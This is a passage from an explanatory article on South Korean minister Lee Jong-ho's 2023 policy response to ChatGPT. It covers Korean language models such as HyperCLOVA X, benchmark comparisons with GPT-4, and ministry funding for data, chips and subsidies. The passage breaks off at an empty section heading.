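# Lee Jong-ho's response to ChatGPT and generative AI in 2023

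## Lee Jong-ho and his ministry when ChatGPT arrived

Lee Jong-ho is a South Korean semiconductor engineer who served as Minister of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) under President Yoon Suk-yeol from May 2022 to August 2024. On 30 November 2022, less than seven months into his term, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. Companies worldwide then raced to build similar systems. Korean companies already had their own models, and during 2023 Lee argued for supporting them, directed public funding to data and computing, and responded to concerns about the risks.

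### A chip engineer as minister

Lee studied electronics at Kyungpook National University and took his doctorate at Seoul National University. After a postdoctoral post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he taught at Kyungpook, moved to Seoul National University as a professor in 2009 and became director of its semiconductor research centre in 2018, according to his official CV published by Austria's science ministry (BMBWF, *Minister of Science and ICT*, 2023). His best-known work is the bulk FinFET, a three-dimensional transistor that makes phones and tablets faster, which he patented in the United States in 2003. In 2018 a Texas jury found that Samsung Electronics had wilfully infringed the patent and set damages at 400 million dollars, according to Kim's *Minister Nominee Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*. Samsung reportedly settled before the final judgment.

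Yoon had visited Lee's research centre in May 2021, shortly after deciding to run for president, and received a four-hour lesson on semiconductors. Kim reports that this visit influenced Lee's nomination in April 2022. Some people at government research institutes complained that personal ties had counted for more than reputation in the choice, and doubted that a chip specialist knew enough about other fields.

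Lee's early AI policy was mostly chip policy. On 27 June 2022 he chaired a first strategy meeting on AI semiconductors and announced 1.02 trillion won of research spending over five years, as The Asia Business Daily's *1 Trillion Investment in AI Semiconductors* reported. On 12 December, twelve days after ChatGPT's release, the ministry presented K-Cloud, a plan to develop Korean chips for data centres over eight years, according to Daum News' *800 billion won of Korean taxpayer money going into AI chips*. The ministry had surely begun preparing a programme of that length before anyone there had tried the chatbot. Its work plan for 2023, announced on 28 December, covered much more than chips. Oh's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Foster Strategic Technologies and Future Industries* led with 25 trillion won for strategic technologies by 2027, a space industry, cheaper 5G tariffs and precautions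 against another data-centre fire like the one that had knocked out KakaoTalk, a messaging service.

Lee left in the summer of 2024. On 18 July, Yoon nominated Yoo Sang-im, a materials engineer from the same university, to replace him. Yoon gave Yoo his appointment letter on 19 August, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon Presents Appointment Letter to Science and ICT Minister Yoo Sang-im*.

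### Who controlled what

Lee's ministry paid for research, data sets and computing, promoted the industry, and had published ethical standards for AI. Several other bodies were in charge of the rules that an AI developer would face first. Lee was therefore less powerful than MLex's *South Korea names materials engineering professor as new science minister* (2024) suggests in describing the ministry as in charge of science, information, communications and technology policy, "including artificial intelligence technology".

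The Personal Information Protection Commission oversaw the law on personal data, so it had a large say in what text companies could use for training. The culture ministry handled copyright, and on 24 February 2023 it set up a working group on AI and copyright law. One of the group's main questions was whether developers may freely use human work without permission, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism Takes Proactive Measures Against Copyright Disputes*. The ministry also had 37 collections of Korean text, containing about 2.2 billion morphemes (the smallest meaningful units of a language), and a second working group was to improve them, according to the same newspaper's *Government to Promote Development of Korean-style ChatGPT*. The Financial Services Commission made rules for banks and had issued its own AI guidelines in 2022, according to Chambers'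 *Artificial Intelligence 2025*.

The presidential committee on Digital Platform Government, Yoon's programme to join up public services online, was largely responsible for the government's own use of AI. Its chairman, Koh Jean, wanted to apply the new models to welfare, disasters and citizens' complaints, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Shock Brought by ChatGPT... Government Launches National Response*. Individual ministries also ran projects. *챗GPT 활용 스마트 행정* (한, 2023) lists AI safety equipment at the labour ministry, teaching software at the education ministry, surveillance technology at the defence ministry and AI infrastructure at the science ministry.

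Lee could fund a Korean model but could not decide alone whose writing or personal data might go into it. He therefore presented his main plan on 14 April 2023 at a joint briefing with Koh and Ko Hak-soo, the head of the privacy commission. The Asia Business Daily's *Minister of Science and ICT* describes the briefing.

### Language models, hyperscale AI and generative AI

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word. During training, the program guesses a word, compares its guess with the real one, and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its guesses, to make the right word more likely next time. To write a reply, it predicts a word, adds it to the text, and predicts again. These models had grown quickly. According to *ChatGPT는 혁신의 도구가 될 수 있을까* (김, 2023), a Korean briefing from January 2023 that credits ChatGPT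 as co-author, OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018, had 117 million parameters, and the version behind ChatGPT had 175 billion.

GPT-3, an earlier model, was already that large, so size alone does not explain the sensation ChatGPT caused. OpenAI had added a round of training in which people scored the model's answers. Lee Kyung-jeon gave an example of the effect in The Asia Business Daily's February 2023 interview, *Professor Lee Kyung-jeon, Kyung Hee University*. When asked how many eyes a foot has, GPT-3 answered two, while GPT-3.5, which had the added training, answered that a foot has no eyes.

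Korean policymakers called this family of systems 초거대 AI, which has been translated as "hyperscale", "super-large", "hyper-large" and "supermassive" AI. In 2021 the ministry used the term for AI with hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, which needs very large data sets and supercomputers, according to Koo's *Public and Private Sectors Collaborate to Build a Supermassive AI Ecosystem*. Korea University's *ChatGPT등 AI의 기본 활용 가이드라인* (2023) defines "generative AI" as AI that learns from existing text, images, sound, video or code and makes new content of a similar kind. ChatGPT fits both definitions, but a model can fit only one. A small image generator, for example, would be generative but not hyperscale.

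In practice, the terms "generative AI" and "hyperscale AI" overlapped. *초거대·생성 AI의 국내외 현황과 이슈* (조, 2023), an article by a computer engineer at Gachon University, first treats generative AI as a part of hyperscale AI, then allows that it includes other kinds of model as well. Officials relied on the older term, hyperscale AI. *Digital Policy Vision and Strategy for Leading Digital Korea*, by Kangyong Lee, head of a digital strategy team, presented ChatGPT as a version of "hyper-scale AI" that OpenAI had tuned for conversation. This wording was convenient for the ministry, which had run a hyperscale AI policy since 2021, because it made ChatGPT a new addition to an existing programme.

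### What Korea already had

That programme began under Lee's predecessor, Lim Hyesook. On 7 September 2021 she opened a series of strategy meetings between the government and large technology companies, including Naver, Kakao, Samsung Electronics and the three big telecoms operators. In Koo's account, the plans discussed at the first meeting were much like those of 2023. Companies would let small firms use their models, the government would help with computing power and data, and both sides would look for changes to copyright, patent and privacy law. The meetings were supposed to take place every six months, but the third was not held until 8 March 2023, when the fourth was due.

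Naver, the country's leading internet portal, had the best-documented model. A timeline on slides from SPRI, a software policy institute, places Naver's HyperCLOVA in May 2021, after only GPT-3 and China's Pan-Gu among models of that size. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring* that Naver built it because Korean made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training data by character count. Naver's researchers collected about 560 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly half of them from blogs. If a morpheme counts as roughly one token, the culture ministry's 2.2 billion morphemes come to less than half a percent of that total.

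Naver's team also changed how they split Korean text for the model. GPT-3's method breaks a Korean character into three bytes, none of which means anything by itself. Naver's team first split sentences into morphemes, separating nouns from the particles attached to them. Training a version with 82 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens took 13.4 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips.

The model performed well in Korean but poorly outside it. Given 70 examples, it correctly judged whether a Korean film review was favourable 88.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% for an older system trained for the task. On translation from Korean into English, it scored 10.4 on a standard measure, compared with 40.3 for a specialised system. Kim and colleagues suspected that the model had been trained on too little English.

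Other companies had models too, but the published sizes conflict. 조's table, from a government science council, lists LG's Exaone at 300 billion parameters, HyperCLOVA at 84 billion, Kakao's KoGPT at 30 billion, and the models of KT and SK Telecom at 18 billion each. KED Global's *S.Korean IT firms rush for tie-ups to compete with ChatGPT* (2023) lists HyperCLOVA at 204 billion, presumably referring to a larger version than the one in Naver's paper. Four months later, KED Global's *KT, Naver chosen as suppliers of S.Korea's hyperscale AI project* (2023) put KT's model at 2 billion and HyperCLOVA's successor at 2.4 billion, figures so low that they look like mistranslations. By the council's figures, only LG's model met the ministry's 2021 threshold of hundreds of billions of parameters, and LG could not offer it as a Korean-language service.

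Kangyong Lee's slides nevertheless list Korea as one of four countries with independent hyperscale AI, alongside the United States, China and Israel. That count holds only if models are assigned to their owner's home country, because DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had built a very large model called Gopher. Still, Korea was one of the few countries with several companies building such models. The Korean firms lacked a product that people wanted. 조 wrote in June 2023 that they were struggling to turn their models into a business because the output was not reliable enough.

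### ChatGPT in Korea

Koreans could compare ChatGPT's arrival to March 2016, when Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, lost in Seoul to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. The Asia Business Daily's *Between AlphaGo and ChatGPT* described the new wave as at least as big. People had only watched AlphaGo, but anyone could use ChatGPT, and by one survey a third of Koreans had tried it. That figure appears in a presentation by 조, Seoul's superintendent of education (a different person from the Gachon engineer), along with a late March 2023 poll of 5,217 of the city's teachers and education staff. About 70% of those polled were very or somewhat interested in ChatGPT. The presentation's headline figure of 90% can be reached only by counting the 19% who chose the middle answer as interested.

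Companies pursued their own AI projects but worried about what their staff were typing into ChatGPT, an American service. Naver was working with Samsung on chips for HyperCLOVA and planned a search service, SearchGPT, for the first half of the year, while KT had teamed up with the chip start-up Rebellions. Baek reported in *Korean companies scramble to issue guidelines for ChatGPT over data leak fears* that SK hynix had blocked ChatGPT on its internal network, the steelmaker POSCO allowed it only through a company platform, and Samsung had warned employees against misuse. Korea University was more permissive. Its guidelines of 15 March upheld students' right to use such tools but warned of plagiarism and cheating.

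The ministry held lectures on ChatGPT for its staff. The first introduced the chatbot and its possible uses in government work. The second, on Monday 3 April, explained how it works, and Lee and his vice ministers attended. The speaker was Sung Won-yong, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University who works on speech recognition and neural networks, the layered mathematical structures inside a language model. Sung explained how these networks make the accuracy of an answer depend on the wording of the question. He then described how Microsoft, with Bing, and Kakao, with a chatbot, were trying to make up for ChatGPT's weaknesses.

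Two newspapers reported Lee's reason for the lectures in English. In The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Conducts Basic Principles Training on ChatGPT*, he promises all employees further chances to learn the principles of AI "so they can refer to them when formulating policies related to Chat.GPT". Baek's shorter version has the same meaning. The reason is sensible, but the timing was tight. Most of the ministry's hyperscale AI plan must have been drafted by the time Sung spoke, because the ministry published it eleven days later, on 14 April.

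That plan, worth 390.1 billion won for the year according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Invests 390.1 Billion Won in Super Large AI*, was the first in a series of announcements. Those in the first half of the year mostly supported industry, up to the K-Cloud launch covered in The Asia Business Daily's *Government Launches 'K-Cloud Project' in Full Swing*. Those in the second half dealt more with rules and risks. The September plan covered both, as The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Industry Growth through 'Nationwide AI Normalization'* shows, and Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MSIT Digital Rights Charter* gives the date of the charter that followed.

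| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March | Third government-industry AI strategy meeting, in Pangyo |
| 14 April | Ministry's plan to strengthen Korea's hyperscale AI |
| Early June | Selection of four companies to supply AI models to smaller firms and public bodies |
| 26 June | Launch of the first phase of K-Cloud |
| 16 August | Ministry's legal group on AI |
| 13 September | Ministry's plan to spread AI through daily life, industry and government |
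| 25 September | Digital Bill of Rights |
| 25 October | Ministry's plan for AI trustworthiness |
| 1–2 November | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England |

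## The case for Korean models against American ones

Lee made his case for Korean models mainly on two occasions in the spring of 2023: the strategy meeting with technology companies on 8 March, at Kakao's offices in Pangyo, south of Seoul, and the joint briefing on 14 April. The English versions of his remarks are newspaper translations. Put together, they make an argument in four steps:

1. ChatGPT is nothing new. It is what results when a company trains a hyperscale model with a great deal of data and computing power, and Korean policy already supported both.
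2. Hyperscale AI will be central to the competitiveness of industry and of the nation, because it will make knowledge work more productive in fields such as medicine, finance and law.
3. Korea has assets of its own. Its companies are already building such models, it can do better than English-based services on Korean matters, and it digitised its medical data earlier than other countries.
4. Korea should therefore start from a Korean-language platform, sell first to non-English-speaking countries, and aim to be the world's best in specialised fields such as medicine.

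The translations do not always agree. In Baek Byung-yeul's *Gov't to reveal policy measure for hyperscale AI industry*, Lee calls hyperscale AI itself the basis for Korea's competitiveness. In what looks like the same passage in The Asia Business Daily, the basis is the government's earlier work on data, computing, research and ethics. That version fits the speech better, because Lee went on to say that Korean companies had started building hyperscale AI on that basis.

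Lee did not name any Korean model in his reported remarks at either event. Naver had announced HyperCLOVA X nine days before the March meeting and released it in August, but Lee is not known to have mentioned it by name.

At the April briefing, Lee also said he was willing to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, if he received an official request, according to The Asia Business Daily. Altman was planning a world tour that included Korea, and he came to Seoul on 9 June. Lee Young, the minister responsible for small firms and start-ups, held a public conversation with him, as JeongYoung Kim's *Sam Altman, the 'Father of ChatGPT,' Visits Korea* (2023) describes. Altman also spent an hour with President Yoon, who told him that ChatGPT had given "very decent results" for his New Year's speech, according to The Korea Times' *President Yoon, OpenAI CEO discuss ways to enhance AI cooperation*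 (2023). Altman's main advice was that Korea should focus on chips, Lee Jong-ho's own field, according to *Altman pinpoints chips as Korea's focus in talks with Yoon* (2023). Press reports of the visit do not mention Lee Jong-ho, so he and Altman probably did not meet.

### "Nothing new"

Lee acknowledged that ChatGPT had caused a stir, noting that it had passed 100 million users in less than three months and that many people called it a game changer. His argument was about the ingredients, and he was largely right about them. Korean policy also predated ChatGPT, with the strategy meetings that began in 2021.

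But Lee's list of ingredients left out the added training that set ChatGPT apart from GPT-3. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes how Naver did this training for its own model. Naver's engineers first trained HyperCLOVA X on good answers prepared by people. They then built a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used the second model's scores to train the first. This followed a method that OpenAI had published in 2022.

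If ChatGPT really was just data and computing power, though, the advantage would go to whoever could buy the most of both, and that would not be Korea. Baek Sang-yeop, chief executive of Kakao Enterprise, said something close to this at the March meeting. He warned that if Korean companies slowed down, global companies with "tremendous capital and speed" would engulf them. He asked for public support for large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training a model, and for ways to give start-ups access to them. Lee promised to reform regulations, find new research projects and look closely at the supply of skilled people.

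The ministry later agreed with Baek's assessment. 과학기술정보통신부's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), a plan the ministry submitted under Lee's successor, put Korean models more than a year behind American ones. It also described the country's computing resources as far too small for developing high-performance models, although Korea had already understood that such models needed them.

### Using AI and owning it

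Lee's forecast about productivity does not by itself support Korean models, because a Korean hospital or law firm could become more productive by using GPT-4. Some of the executives in Pangyo were already thinking more about use than ownership. Lee Se-young, head of the start-up Wrtn, said Korean companies were focusing on AI infrastructure and the country needed to develop applications too. Kim Yoo-won, chief executive of Naver Cloud, thought the important question was who would make bold services that help people in daily life.

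Baek Sang-yeop argued against depending on foreign suppliers on commercial grounds, saying that global companies might help Korean customers at first and then raise prices beyond what those customers could afford. Ha Jung-woo, head of Naver's AI research centre, made a political argument in a May 2023 lecture covered by The Asia Business Daily. He said that once Korea depended on Microsoft and Google for the technology, even the state would find such companies hard to manage.

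Naver responded to this worry with a product, "sovereign AI". Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, an account by Naver on a European Commission website, defines the term as AI infrastructure and a model that let a country or company fully own and control its data. Naver planned to install HyperCLOVA X inside a customer's own data centre, so that the customer's data would never leave the building. Choi Soo-yeon, Naver's chief executive, claimed in Maeil Business Newspaper's *Naver in prime position for hyper-scale AI B2B competition* (2023) that its global rivals had not solved this problem. Several banks and securities firms had agreed to work with Naver by then. The product was a reasonable one to sell after the scare over staff typing company secrets into ChatGPT.

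Korean models could therefore compete with American ones on general ability, on knowledge of Korea, or on control, meaning who owns the model, sets the price and holds the data. A model can do well on one and badly on another. In his April remarks, Lee relied mostly on the argument about knowledge of Korea.

### GPT-4 in Korean

Kim Yoo-won, an executive at a company that had grown through Korean search, had doubts about how long the language would protect Korean companies. He said in March that Korean and English had been almost incompatible in search engines, but that in AI the gap was "narrowing significantly" and would narrow further.

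Six days later OpenAI released GPT-4. To test it in other languages, OpenAI used Microsoft's translation software to translate MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents the results as a chart, and the accounting firm KPMG lists some of the values. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English and 77.0% in Korean. Its Korean score was higher than the 70.1% that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had scored in English.

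The translated MMLU mainly measures whether a model can apply in Korean what it has learned in other languages, so GPT-4's score does not show that it knew much about Korea. The questions come from American exams, and translating them does not change their subject. Some assume familiarity with American government or slang, and none requires knowledge of Korean culture. Machine translation also introduces mistakes and unnatural phrasing, which may have lowered GPT-4's score.

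*KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead uses questions from original Korean exams. It has 35,030 questions in 45 subjects, mostly from professional licensing exams. One question is how far an apartment block must legally stand from a road, and another is which method brewers do not use for traditional Korean rice wine. Two of the researchers checked each of 450 sample questions and judged that 20.4% required knowledge of Korean culture, society or law. The rest covered subjects that are the same everywhere, such as mathematics, so KMMLU also largely tests general ability, but in natural Korean.

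### HyperCLOVA X against GPT-4

HyperCLOVA X is a family of language models with a larger version, HCX-L, and a smaller one, HCX-S. Korean makes up about a third of the training data, other languages (mainly English) another third, and computer code the rest. Naver kept its method of splitting Korean words into meaningful parts, so GPT-4 needs 2.1 times as many tokens as HyperCLOVA X for the same Korean documents. Using fewer tokens makes a model cheaper to run and lets it process longer texts.

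When Naver announced HyperCLOVA X in February 2023, it said the model had learned 6,500 times more Korean than ChatGPT, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils 'HyperCLOVA X'* (2023). Naver's account on Futurium makes the comparison with GPT-3 and omits the word "Korean", which makes the claim impossible. Even with "Korean" included, the figure mostly reflects how little Korean GPT-3 was trained on, and it doesn't show how HyperCLOVA X compares with GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI did not disclose.

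At the release on 24 August, Choi put Naver's spending on AI at about 1 trillion won over five years. The headline of one report, *Naver's HyperClova X AI unrivaled in Hangeul* (2023), summed up the sales pitch (Hangeul is the Korean alphabet), but at least one other model was competitive with it on the published tests.

| Test | GPT-4 | HyperCLOVA X (HCX-L) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU, all subjects | 59.95 | 53.40 | Son and colleagues |
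| KMMLU, Korean history | 35 | 44 | Son and colleagues |
| HAE-RAE (Korean vocabulary, history and reading) | 65.60 | 84.14 | NAVER Cloud |
| KoBigBench (Naver's own Korean test) | 78.38 | 78.68 | NAVER Cloud |
| Average of two English tests | 62.13 | 53.38 | NAVER Cloud |

GPT-4 scored higher than the Korean model on KMMLU overall. It led by about nine points in science and engineering but only four in the humanities and social sciences, and it scored lower in Korean history. Several members of the KMMLU team worked at Naver Cloud, so a bias against the Korean model is unlikely.

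The team also had some models write out their reasoning before answering 4,104 harder questions. HyperCLOVA X improved from 17% to 27%, while GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, fell from 31% to 25%. Most of the American model's loss came in the humanities and social sciences and in miscellaneous subjects. The researchers suspected that the model could not reason reliably about specifically Korean matters.

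In its own report, Naver gave HyperCLOVA X a much bigger lead over GPT-4 in Korean, 81.41 to 71.99. That average covers only HAE-RAE and KoBigBench, and the models practically tied on KoBigBench, so the lead comes from HAE-RAE, mostly from its vocabulary questions. HyperCLOVA X led 82 to 38 on loan words, but both models scored 81 in reading comprehension, and GPT-4 was slightly ahead in general knowledge. Naver left KMMLU out of the comparison, citing limits on its access to the rival models. Adding the KMMLU scores would cut the lead from about nine points to about four, but this is a rough estimate because the two teams tested different versions of GPT-4.

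Lee was right, then, that a Korean company could do better on "details related to Korea", but the advantage was narrow and required more than training on Korean text. Polyglot-Ko, an open model trained only on Korean, scored 29% on KMMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The largest version of Llama 2, from the American company Meta, scored 40%, although its training data contained only about 1.2 billion tokens of Korean, against at least 167 billion for Polyglot-Ko. Son and colleagues attribute the difference to the much larger amount of computing used to train the multilingual models, the same problem Baek Sang-yeop warned about.

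Their results also suggest a cheaper way to get a good Korean model. Developers took Yi, a Chinese model that scored 44%, added Korean words to its vocabulary and trained it on another 40 billion tokens. This raised its score to 50%, three points below HyperCLOVA X. A company that only wants a model with a decent knowledge of Korea might well choose this approach, but one that wants control has to consider that somebody else will decide what the next version of Yi is like.

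### Medicine and foreign markets

Lee gave medicine as his example of a field where Korea could lead the world. GPT-4 had made some progress there before he spoke. *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors* (2023) tested the model on the exam for practitioners of traditional Korean medicine, a highly local subject. With plain instructions, GPT-4 scored 51.82%, below the pass mark of 60%. Its score rose to 66.18% after the researchers added notes on Chinese terms, translated the questions into English, tailored the instructions to the exam and had the model settle on an answer over repeated attempts. This was still well below the human candidates' average of 76.7%.

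This weakens the idea that Korean medicine was out of reach for American models, but it does not rebut Lee's point about digitised medical data, because an exam mostly tests what is in textbooks. A model trained on real patients' records could learn things that OpenAI had no way to learn. But those records are personal data, so a Korean company might not have been able to use them.

The plan to sell to non-English-speaking countries also had a weakness, because skill in Korean does not obviously help a model in Arabic or Vietnamese. NAVER Cloud found that HCX-L beat open models on a reasoning test in five of six Asian languages, all except Chinese, but it did not include GPT-4 in that comparison. Its translation tests did include GPT-4, but they were all to or from Korean. HyperCLOVA X was clearly better than GPT-4 from English into Korean, about equal between Korean and Japanese, and clearly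 worse from Korean into Chinese.

In MLex's *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024), Ha Jung-woo said Naver had had some success winning contracts from countries that worried about depending on the superpowers. So Lee had picked a plausible market, but Naver was selling these countries control over their AI, and the Korean language had little to do with it. Ha was less optimistic about Korea itself, which he said had started early but now feared losing the race as others outside the United States and China caught up with multi-billion-dollar support.

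### Korean models in 2026

American models kept improving in Korean. On the Korean professional licensing exams in *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 79.36% when allowed to reason first, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 75.86%. These are good marks, though they are not directly comparable with scores on the 2024 test because the questions differ.

In April 2025, Naver claimed that small versions of HyperCLOVA X, with 3 billion parameters or fewer, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in Korean and on cost, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Naver claims its open source HyperClova AI models can rival ChatGPT 4o* (2025). At the same event, Kim Yoo-won, who had spoken in 2023 about the shrinking language gap, based his case on control, arguing that sovereign AI was a necessity "directly tied to national security".

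The best recent evidence on general ability comes from a state competition to develop a national model. In August 2026 Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Lee Gyu-lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that this score ranked it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. The other three Korean entries, from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, all scored above 31. The ministry said that the gap to the world's top models had narrowed since the previous round. Naver's team had been eliminated in January, but the company kept developing its own models, including *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026).

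For a country of Korea's size this is a strong result, and much better than Baek Sang-yeop's warning suggested, but it is still some way behind the leaders. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that the four teams averaged 9.48 points out of 25 on the international index, but 13.05 out of 15 on a test by the National Information Society Agency, which runs many of the ministry's AI programmes. The agency's test included Korean alongside mathematics, safety and other subjects. It may simply have been easier, and the results include no American scores on it, so the contrast does not prove a home advantage.

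Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said that small models alone would hardly close the gap with the global companies (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). The ministry was discussing a new system of support for a top-tier Korean model (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*).

Control is now official policy in a way it was not in Lee's 2023 remarks. A July 2026 plan aims to reduce reliance on the big foreign companies by offering public AI services to the 21 million Koreans who use free chatbots. Services must use at least 80% Korean models to receive support with computing costs, according to Kim and Han (2026), in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*. The government would hardly need this quota if Korean users and developers already chose domestic models for their ability.

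## What the ministry did for Korean models and Korean-language data

In 2023 Lee's ministry left companies to build language models and supported them indirectly, by paying for training text, data centres with Korean chips, and other organisations' use of the models. The state took a direct approach two years later, after Lee had left, by holding a competition to build a national model.

### Text for training

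Under the plan of 14 April, the ministry would build 200 types of specialised training data by 2027, equal to 150,000 books and chosen to meet industry's needs. Some would be in the languages of Southeast Asia and the Middle East, where Lee hoped Korean companies would sell. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry would also build 130 types of Korean corpora to improve the models' Korean.

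A model trained mostly on English can apply much of its general ability in Korean, as GPT-4's scores showed, but it still lacks facts missing from its training data. Many Korean tenants, for instance, pay their landlord one very large refundable deposit instead of monthly rent, an arrangement called *jeonse*. Korean court rulings and property forums are full of its rules and disputes, but English texts rarely mention them. A model can learn about them only if someone supplies texts that discuss them.

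The planned amount of text was modest. *S.Korea plans to make digital platform gov't based on large-scale AI* (Jin-Won Kim, 2023) gives 1.5 million books in its headline but 150,000 in its text, and the headline is probably wrong. At roughly 100,000 tokens per book, 150,000 books come to 15 billion tokens, less than 3% of what Naver had collected for its first HyperCLOVA. That could fill gaps in a model's knowledge of law or medicine, but no company could train a large model on it alone.

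The culture ministry had started a separate effort in February. Its corpus group, which included researchers from the National Institute of the Korean Language, was to improve the ministry's existing collections and produce another 1 billion morphemes of high-quality text by 2027. The culture ministry also planned to distribute 25 collections totaling about 120 million morphemes in 2023 and to pilot a test of models on Korean society and culture. Park Bo-gyun, the culture minister, promised that companies could train their models "without worrying about copyright issues and data collection costs", in The Asia Business Daily's translation.

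The costs were easier to deal with than copyright. Three years later, the government was still planning legal changes to let developers use copyrighted works without uncertainty, according to the national AI strategy committee's action plan (국가인공지능전략위원회, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, 2026).

It is unclear how many of the 330 data types and corpora the science ministry has delivered, and the deadline is still a year away. The state of Korea's public data may be one reason. The committee counted about 200 data platforms, which were poorly standardised and held out-of-date data. It wanted a law requiring publicly funded projects to register their training data on a central site, AI Hub. Medical data, which Lee had named as a Korean advantage, also remained fragmented, partly because most hospitals are private.

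### Korean chips

In December 2022 the ministry had presented K-Cloud, a programme to put Korean chips into data centres, which it hoped would cut the cost and power consumption of AI. Oh's *Ministry of Science and ICT Accelerates 'K-Cloud' with 100 Billion Won Investment* describes three stages between 2023 and 2030. Companies would first install neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed for AI that were just coming onto the market. Two generations of processing-in-memory chips would follow. These do some of the calculating inside the memory, which saves energy by moving less data between memory and processor.

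Lee launched the first stage on 26 June 2023. FuriosaAI, Rebellions and Sapeon Korea would supply the chips, and NHN Cloud, KT Cloud and Naver Cloud would provide the data centres and cloud services. Start-ups such as Upstage would develop AI services to run on them, and KT would test its own large model, Mideum. The Asia Business Daily reports that the ministry had doubled the planned capacity to 39.9 petaflops (39.9 quadrillion calculations per second). More than half would go into NHN's data centre.

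That is little computing power by the standards of language models. Naver trained the first HyperCLOVA on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips. Each A100 performs about 0.3 petaflops, so the whole first stage equalled roughly 130 of them on paper. The comparison is loose because chipmakers measure speed at different levels of numerical precision, but the first stage could at best show that Korean chips were good enough to run finished models. It did almost nothing to relieve the shortage of training capacity that Baek Sang-yeop of Kakao Enterprise had raised in March.

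Korean chips have since made some progress. Upstage's team earned high marks in the national model competition partly for using FuriosaAI's chips, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). *국가 AI역량 강화방안 후속조치* (2025), a joint follow-up plan by several ministries, set a target for Korean chips to make up as much as half of a new national computing centre by 2030. But the 2026 action plan gave the ministry until the end of that year just to work out how to adopt them on a large scale, and the state still buys from Nvidia when it makes large purchases for training models.

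### Paying for customers

At the March meeting in Pangyo, one participant asked for measures to help venture companies that could not afford access to the large models. In June, the ministry responded by working with the NIA to pick four Korean suppliers (Naver, KT and two smaller firms, maum.ai and AiV.ai) and 124 users, including small companies, start-ups and public institutions. The users could compare the models before choosing one. The state then covered the usage fees, along with training and advice on building a service, according to KED Global. The ministry and the NIA selected Naver more than two months before it released HyperCLOVA X.

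The April plan also included five "flagship" projects in law, medicine, psychological counselling, culture and the arts, and academic research. Asia Economy reports that the ministry wanted AI to assist the experts in these fields. Other projects would bring the models into government offices. For the longer term, the ministry planned to train 65,000 AI specialists at universities by 2027 and teach a million citizens to use large models.

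The June scheme was probably the most useful part of the package for suppliers. They had models but few paying customers, and a subsidy of this kind brings in both income and users to learn from. The scheme is weaker evidence of demand, because a company that gets HyperCLOVA X for free hasn't shown that it would choose it over GPT-4, which the scheme didn't offer.

### What each budget covers

The government announced several large sums for AI within about a year, and some of them overlap. For example, K-Cloud's call for proposals in 2023 drew partly on existing programmes for AI vouchers and cloud software. In January 2023, before the hyperscale AI plan, the government announced 712.9 billion won for ten core AI projects that year (Oh, *Government to Invest 710 Billion Won to Lead 'Nationwide AI Normalization'*).

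A very similar figure for 2024 comes from Smart City Korea's April 2024 notice, *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'*. Its English text is a garbled machine translation in which the ministry spends 69 billion won on 7,102 tasks. The translation evidently mixed up the two numbers, because the notice's figures for four groups of projects add up to 710.2 billion won and 69 tasks once the decimal points are restored.

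| Announced | Billion won | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 826.2 | 2023–2030 | K-Cloud, all three stages | Oh |
| January 2023 | 712.9 | 2023 | Ten core AI projects across government | Oh |
| April 2023 | 390.1 | 2023 | The ministry's hyperscale AI plan | The Asia Business Daily |
| September 2023 | 909 | 2024 | Several ministries' projects to spread AI use | The Asia Business Daily |
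| April 2024 | 710.2 | 2024 | 69 projects to spread AI use | Smart City Korea |

The last two rows both largely concern AI in daily life, industry and public administration in 2024. If they describe one programme, it shrank by 22% in under seven months. The reason is unclear. Yoon's government cut state research spending by about 15% in 2024, which may have contributed, but these projects mostly funded the use of AI, so a research cut is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

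The effect of the cut on AI research is also uncertain. In September 2023, after the cut had been proposed, Lee promised new AI research for 2024, including joint projects with leading universities in the United States, Canada and the European Union. He evidently meant to spare at least some of the field.

These sums were all small compared with the ministry's AI budget for 2026, which is 5.1 trillion won according to a Korea University presentation, *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (2026). The 390.1 billion won was about twice what Naver spent on AI in an average year, and the ministry had to divide it among data, chips, research and training.

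### Were American firms shut out?

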